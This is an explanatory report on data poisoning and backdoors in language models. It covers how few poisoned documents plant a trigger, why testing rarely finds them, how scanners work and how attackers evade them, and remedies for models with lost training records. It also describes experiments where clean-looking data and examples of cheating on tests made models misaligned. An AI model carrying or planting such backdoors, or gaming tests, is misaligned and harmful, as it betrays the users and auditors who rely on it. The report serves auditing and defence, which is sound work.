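Surprisingly little poisoned text can plant a backdoor in a language model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on such poisoning up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the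 training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

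A public summary is little help in finding backdoors, because the 250 documents could come from a source thousands of times too small to reach the EU template's 3% threshold for naming a public dataset.

The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, though they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

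Later evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted through pretraining data can survive clean post-training, and that ordinary capability tests did not detect them. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. An auditor therefore can't assume that later training disabled any backdoors in an older model.

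### A million clean answers

Suppose an auditor gives a model *N* random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After a million prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million.

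That is good evidence about accidental failures in ordinary use, provided the prompts resemble ordinary use, but almost no evidence about a rare trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the trigger, the failure rate really is below three in a million, and the test would miss the backdoor 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who knows the trigger can set off the backdoor at will.

Trying out possible triggers one by one doesn't get far either. The small open model used for most of the experiments by Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The number of possible eight-token triggers is

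*49,152⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁷*

A million prompts that each tried a different trigger would cover about 3 in every 10³² possible triggers. The largest vocabulary in the same paper, 151,665 tokens, allows roughly 8,000 times as many.

The search is sometimes easier than this count implies. An attacker may choose a shorter trigger, and *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that testers can find single-token triggers by working through a list of candidates. Backdoors also often respond to part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

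Triggers based on meaning generalize in a similar way. In one of the *ToxScreen* models, a backdoor trained on phrases about one concept also responded to mentions of other prominent US political figures. A tester could therefore discover the trigger's general subject without learning the attacker's exact phrases.

Auditors who can only send prompts to a model can somewhat improve their chances of finding a backdoor by feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared this method with repeating the same prompts, using six models with planted backdoors. Repeating the prompts exposed a backdoor in 0.8% of the combinations of prompt and model. Feeding the answers back, which made the conversation drift, raised this to 19.2%, but more than 80% of the combinations still revealed nothing.

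Even a tester who finds the trigger by chance has to recognise the result. While gibberish is obvious, a subtle security flaw is easy to miss in a page of working code.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

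Their first theorem concerns an auditor who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any *classifier* (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input for which the original and altered models give different answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The altered model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature.

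The second theorem is more unsettling, though it covers far fewer models. Even an auditor with every parameter and all the training data can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple designs, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer.

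Both theorems assume that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing time and that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. They show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The second theorem does not cover large language models.

Both also assume that the attacker controls the training. Someone who can only poison the data has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted this way are probably detectable. Khilar cites a later argument for the same view. A poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples, so an attacker can't use a trigger that is too hard to learn, and an auditor with the parameters should be able to reconstruct any trigger the model can learn. The scanners described below depend on this being true. However, an auditor who doesn't know who trained a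 model can't rule out a dishonest trainer.

### What scanners detect

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their scanner exploits the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its fine-tuning data, using 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in that text.
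3. It scores each string for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied and very different from its usual ones.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

Two other recent methods compare the suspect model with a clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for subjects on which their activity differs.

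Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the parameters of the model's trusted ancestor from the suspect's, then looks for a token to which the changed parameters respond unusually strongly, compared with those of a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same ancestor. An auditor who doesn't know the ancestor would first have to identify it, perhaps with Zhu and colleagues' parameter comparison.

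| Method | What the auditor needs | Results | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that vary or depend on context; backdoors whose examples the model didn't memorise |
| Matched copy by Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's files and a clean public model | Unusual activity in all eight backdoored models | Arbitrary strings with no related subject |
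| Parameter comparison by Khilar | The model's files, its ancestor and a few clean relatives | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Backdoors designed to evade it |

The Microsoft scanner has the best evidence, but its detection rate of about 87% applies only to the backdoors in the experiment. The researchers had planted 45 of the 47 themselves, using two behaviours from earlier research. The scanner's last step also depends partly on what the auditor suspects. To detect the insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, and an auditor worried about something else would need a different check.

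The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the formula for *p* gives an upper bound of about 21% on its false-positive rate. Suppose a download site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. At the rates above, the scanner would catch about nine. If its false-positive rate were only 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models, and 13 trials are too few to distinguish 1% from zero. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and says it isn't a "silver bullet".

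The matched copy works best on triggers with a meaning, where the Microsoft scanner is weakest. In one test model, the backdoor responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly from prompts on other subjects, which would have given an auditor a good clue. For several models, though, the strongest signals came from prompts containing the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

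Attackers can also adapt. Khilar built backdoors designed to escape the parameter comparison, and one kind escaped it every time and still worked as well as before. The evasion that Haselhorst and colleagues tried worked less well for the attacker, because it cut the backdoor's reliability from 100% to below 50%, but they tested it on only the Harry Potter backdoor.

The three methods are also unproven on larger models. Khilar's 14 successes were on models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the other two methods haven't been shown to work above 14 billion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, concludes that models are growing faster than defences against backdoors are improving. Even knowing the hidden behaviour doesn't always reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out the meaning of toy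 backdoors' triggers from the behaviour they caused, but failed in more realistic settings.

Outsiders can't use any of the three methods in the table on a hosted model.

### What a training record would add

A good record is most useful once somebody has something specific to search for. Suppose a customer reports that Heron, the invented model from 2023, writes nonsense after a certain phrase. Its developer still has the training text and can search it for the phrase. If the search finds 250 pages from one website, the developer has a likely source, can check whether its other models trained on the same pages, and can leave them out of future training data. Because it has lost the crawl logs, it can't tell when it collected the pages or whether the website had changed hands by then. A developer that had lost the text as well could only confirm that the phrase causes the problem.

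Evidence of a backdoor can also come from the training data. If researchers discover that someone tampered with a public dataset during a particular month, a developer with download dates and file fingerprints can quickly check whether it used the altered version. Without those records, the developer has to treat every model it trained on that dataset as suspect.

Having the training data is much less useful when an auditor has no clue what a backdoor might look like. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. Software can screen all 100 million, but only for patterns that somebody thought to check.

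Harmful data can also look clean. In an experiment from November 2026, described in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt named someone else or no one.

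Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the name and the number task always appear together in the first 5,000 examples, training can link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists include the same task without the German influence, which in their account leaves the name as the best explanation for the German.

The effect extends to harmful traits. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an unusual instruction attached. After training on only those examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. With ordinary examples mixed in, the figure rose to 15.7% under the unusual instruction but stayed at about 4% under a normal one.

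An auditor who checked the suspicious file by training a model on it would therefore have cleared it in both cases. The experiments used small models and data the researchers had constructed, mostly for fine-tuning, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. They do show that an auditor needs to know which files a developer combined, as well as what each file contains. For the number lists, the auditor would also need to know which model wrote them, as with the GPT-3.5 text in Phi-2's training data.

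In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Good records help least when the developer is the attacker. A dishonest developer could falsify the record, but under Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem it wouldn't need to, because it could plant a backdoor while using exactly the training data the client had specified. One remedy they discuss is for the client to supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the developer used them, but the client would have to arrange this before training began.

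## What developers and regulators can do when the record cannot be recovered

A developer that has searched its backups, asked former staff and tested the finished model may still not know what data it used. It then has to decide whether to keep the model in use, and on what terms. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Option | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Who has done it |
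| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare the gap and the evidence for it | False confidence in the record | Staff time, and legal risk if the statement exposes a breach | Microsoft, badly, for Phi-4 |
| Add tests | Inflated scores, measurable bias and some backdoors | New test data, computing time and expert labour | Scale AI, which wrote new maths problems for existing models |
| Narrow the permitted uses | Failures in uses that nobody has tested | Lost customers or more human checking | US drug reviewers, who judged old drugs one use at a time |
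| Replace the model with a documented one | Reliance on a model that nobody can fully audit | Switching, retesting and sometimes weaker performance | No clear case of a company doing so because of missing records |
| Withdraw or delete the model | Continued benefit from unlawfully obtained data | The product, and evidence about its past decisions | Everalbum, a photo app, under a US settlement |

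The options address different harms, so the mildest isn't always the best one to try first. New tests can show a hospital that a tool works on its patients, but they can't make unlawfully collected data lawful. Deleting a biased hiring tool protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already rejected, who may need the tool to prove their case.

Developers should provide a gap statement whichever other option they choose, because buyers and regulators need to know what is missing from the record. The medical-software approach of focusing effort where the risk is greatest works well for the tests.

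Narrowing a model's uses is the best response to failures that tests can't rule out, such as backdoors. A model that drafts letters for a person to check can do less damage than one that sends payments. But checking 2,000 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours of staff time. A developer can enforce limits on a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it has to rely on a licence that users may ignore.

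### Opinion 28/2024 on unlawfully trained models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 on models that a company developed by unlawfully processing personal data (EDPB, 2024). An authority can fine the company, temporarily limit its processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the company cannot erase only that part, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

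Any order has to be proportionate. Authorities may weigh the risk to the people in the data, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

The effect on later use depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting a person's training data, or getting it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A model is not automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers.

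| Who uses the model | Is it anonymous? | Effect of the earlier breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that developed it | No | May make the later use unlawful, depending on the case |
| Another company | No | The same, and authorities consider whether the company checked the model's origins |
| Either | Yes | Shouldn't affect the model's later use |

A company that deploys someone else's model should check that the developer built it lawfully. The EDPB suggests looking at the source of the data, including whether it came from a personal data breach, and at whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks to the people whose data went into the model. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data-protection law, but a deployer can't treat that declaration as conclusive.

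Missing records weaken the developer's position. EU law requires companies to demonstrate compliance, and the EDPB wants authorities to look for documentation such as the web addresses of sources, the privacy measures applied to each source and reports of attacks on the model. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective steps to anonymise the model, it can find that the developer breached its duty of accountability. The developer could run new extraction tests, but the EDPB accepts these only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tested.

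A missing record doesn't prove that the data was unlawful, but it makes it harder for a regulator to choose a proportionate order. Nobody can erase the unlawful part of a dataset without knowing which part that is, and it may also be unclear how much personal data there is. A temporary limit on use while the developer searches and tests seems better than immediate deletion, unless people face a serious risk in the meantime.

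The deployer's position is easier. It can't ignore a court's finding that a model's training was unlawful, but often there is no such finding. If the developer doesn't answer questions about its sources, the deployer should record what it asked and limit the model to low-risk work. This is a reasonable reading of the EDPB's risk-based approach, but an authority may not accept it.

### US orders to delete models

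The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021, it alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users of its photo app and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

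The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that the FTC's order against Everalbum covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the illegally collected data, and gave the company 90 days to comply. In January 2022 Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported that it had complied. The FTC later used the same remedy against WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The privacy group EPIC describes the principle behind the remedy as being that a business should not be able to go on profiting from models built with illegally collected data.

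The WW case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete affected models, even though model use wasn't the real issue. The FTC (2022) let them keep children's data they had collected without proper consent only if they later got the parents' permission. If a company had no record of consent for an account, the safe course was to delete that account's data.

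The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency had already withdrawn an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review its past orders. The Rytr order hadn't required anyone to delete a model, but its withdrawal fits the same change in policy.

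Meador spoke on the day the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it alleged had given nearly three million user photos to an unrelated company without restricting their use. The settlement required no deletion. But The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the recipient, facial-recognition company Clarifai, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. It had received the photos in 2014, and nobody outside the company knows how long it used those models or whether other models derived from them still exist.

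An order like the one against Everalbum is hard to apply if nobody can show what data a model used. Suppose a company has ten face-recognition models and has to delete every one that used a certain set of photos. Its records show that two used the photos and five didn't, but it has no records for the other three. Deleting only the first two might leave an unlawful model in use, but also deleting the three without records might destroy lawful ones.

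The FTC could require the company to delete any model that it can't show was trained without unlawfully obtained data. That would be fair for a small set of face-recognition models, since the company chose what to record. It would go too far for language models, because hardly any developer could prove that a web crawl contained no unlawfully obtained page. Deletion would also hurt companies that innocently built products on the model. Before ordering deletion of a language model, regulators should have some evidence of unlawful data, such as a long extracted passage or a former employee's testimony.

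### Fully open replacements

Replacing a model fixes the problem only if the new one has better records. *Fully open* models come with their training data and code as well as their parameters. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data mixes, the larger pools the mixes were drawn from, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. An auditor can therefore see how the model changed from one stage to the next.

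The computing cost was modest by industry standards. Training the version with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to

*56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million*

This leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the extra training for the later 3.1 version.

Apertus is another example. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which was released in July 2026 and trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, as well as images and audio. It names the main datasets and links to a full list. The developers removed text from websites that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, including text from crawls going back to 2013.

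Even this record had gaps. When the institute published the summary, the code for preparing version 1.5's text was still "soon to come". The institute also ticked "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but didn't name any crawler or any model that generated the data.

Apertus's developers also made it harder for the model to memorise text. They did not train it to predict about one token in every 50, which disrupts its learning of long passages word for word. This protects authors and private individuals but makes extraction tests less useful. Auditors can search Apertus's published data instead. If a model's data were secret, the same technique would remove some of the best evidence available to outsiders.

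The scores below, in percent, come from Ettinger and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 2 are open-weight models released without their training data. The Apertus model is the first version.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 28.7 |
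| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 27.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 76.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 39.9 |

Olmo beat Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 benchmarks in the full comparison, so a model with complete records doesn't have to be weak. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer fully open model that matches or beats open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters.

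The best hosted models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, are far ahead of Olmo 3 and Apertus, but none of these comparisons includes them, so the scores above don't measure the gap. A company that needs the strongest available model therefore can't yet choose a fully open one.

Someone replacing an older model should compare the new model with the old one, not with the best on the market. Olmo 3.1 beat Gemma 2, a 2024 model, on all 16 benchmarks. Part of its advantage comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Still, many users of open models from 2023 or 2024 could probably switch to a documented model without losing quality.

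### Records made during training

A developer can keep a record of its training data without publishing all of it. Before training, it can compute a fingerprint, or *hash*, of each data file, sign the list digitally and give a copy to an outside party. *Atlas* (2025) proposes recording such information inside the training pipeline, close to where each change happens, rather than after the model is finished.

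Signed hashes show that certain files existed but not that the model trained on them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address this with *proof of training data*, a procedure for convincing an auditor that particular data produced a particular model:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a short random number to make a seed.
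2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents.
3. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training.
4. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed and checks that the documents match the checkpoints.

In symbols, the seed is

*s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)*

where *H* is the hash function, the *d*s are the documents, *r* is the random number and ∘ means joining the pieces together. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. A dishonest developer can't simply swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards, because the new order wouldn't fit the saved checkpoints.

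The auditor tests the fit by measuring how well each checkpoint *W* remembers a document *d*:

*M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d*

Memorization of a document is strongest soon after a model trains on it, so *M* should jump at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues showed this using 18 saved checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model. Checking 1% of the documents would take about 1.3% of the original training computation.

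If the developer sets aside the last documents in the order for validation, an auditor with the data and the same seed can also work out exactly which ones they were. Plover's company kept its customer complaints but lost the list of test items. If it had done this, it could have regenerated the list.

Undeclared data is harder to catch, because an auditor can't test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about. It can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the saved parameters. Suppose a developer hid extra documents in nine of the 18 stretches between checkpoints. An auditor who retrained three stretches at random would miss all nine with a probability of

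*9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16 ≈ 10%*

If the developer tampered with only one stretch, the auditor would miss it 83% of the time. Large additions cause a visible jump in the parameters, which shows the auditor where to look, but small ones may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, so it might well miss the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

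Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, criticise the earlier method for this weakness. In their system, a program signs a fingerprint of the data and parameters at every training step, adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and occasionally repeats a step to check it. An auditor can then ask whether a certain document was in the training data. The system slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the signing program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. Even a perfect log wouldn't show whether the developer had the right to use the data.

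A developer can't give an older model this kind of proof, because it didn't derive the seed from the data and may not have saved the checkpoints. It could invent a training history, but Choi and colleagues point out how easily anyone could do that, for example by claiming that training started from the finished parameters. Signing a surviving file today proves only that the file exists today, but is still worth doing to protect what remains.

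Models whose checkpoints and data order survive are a partial exception. Choi and colleagues ran their memory test on Pythia, whose developers had published both but had not planned the training around the test. Few older models have such complete files.

For new models, much simpler records would prevent most of the gaps described so far. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states, the data order, the held-out split and an index of the documents. An auditor can use these to regenerate the data behind any training step and to measure a membership test's false-positive rate on text the model never saw. A company that wants to keep its data private could save the same files without publishing them.

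### A hospital risk classifier from 2021

Suppose that in 2021 a vendor sold a hospital a classifier that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate within two days. The vendor reported that the classifier catches 90% of such patients. The vendor still has the 60,000 patient records it used but has lost the list of which records it held out for testing.

The vendor should first declare that the split is lost and that nobody can now confirm the 90% figure. The hospital should then test the classifier on 2,000 patients first admitted after 2021. During the test, staff should continue routine checks but not see the alerts, because early treatment may prevent a patient from deteriorating and make a correct alert look false.

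Of these patients, 200 deteriorate, and the classifier catches 150 of them, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval is

*0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.06*

The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. The vendor's figure is wrong for this hospital today, whether because of leakage in the original test or because the patients have changed. Until it has something better, the hospital can use the classifier as an extra warning but never as a reason to skip a check.

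Replacement is the best option here because the data survives and a small classifier is cheap to retrain. The vendor should assign patients, not individual visits, to the new split and save the list. Suppose the new model catches 168 of the same 200 patients with no more false alarms than the old one. It finds 30 patients the old model missed but misses 12 the old model found. McNemar's test gives (18 − 1)² / 42 ≈ 6.9, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

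The hospital can then retire the old classifier. It should keep a copy offline in case a patient's family asks why there was no warning in 2023. It would have to delete the model only for a separate reason, such as an order over unlawful use of the patient records.

### An open-weight language model from 2023

Kestrel is a hypothetical open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Its developer described the training data only as "publicly available web data". A German city council uses Kestrel to draft replies to residents' letters.

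The developer may be withholding its records, so the council should ask for them. The council can't force an answer, but the AI Office can. Kestrel is large enough for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so its public summary is due by August 2027. But suppose the developer has gone bankrupt and nobody can find its files.

As a later deployer, the council should look for court rulings and regulators' decisions about Kestrel and record what it finds. It can also compare Kestrel's parameters with those of documented models, in case Kestrel began as a copy of one. To test for bias, it can send pairs of letters that differ only in whether the name is German or Turkish. A backdoor scan is worth trying but would prove little on a model this large.

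Meanwhile, the council can require a clerk to read every draft, and can prevent Kestrel from sending anything itself or opening residents' files. If there are 200 letters a day and each draft takes three minutes to check, the checking takes ten hours. Writing the replies by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 33 hours.

The council should then try a documented model. Apertus 1.5 is the obvious candidate because its training data covers more than a thousand languages, while Olmo 3's developers filtered theirs mainly for English. Published benchmarks won't show how well either model answers a German letter about parking permits, so the council could have Kestrel and Apertus answer 300 old letters and ask clerks to mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If Apertus does about as well as Kestrel, the council should switch.

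If Apertus does much worse, it is defensible to keep Kestrel for drafts that a clerk checks, but not to let it decide who gets housing benefit. A clerk reading one decision at a time would struggle to notice a bias that appears only across hundreds of them.

Deleting the model would achieve less than deleting the hospital's classifier, because the council can erase only its own copy, and other people's copies would stay in use. If a court later found that Kestrel's developer had used stolen personal data, every European organisation still running the model would have to reconsider whether its own use was lawful.
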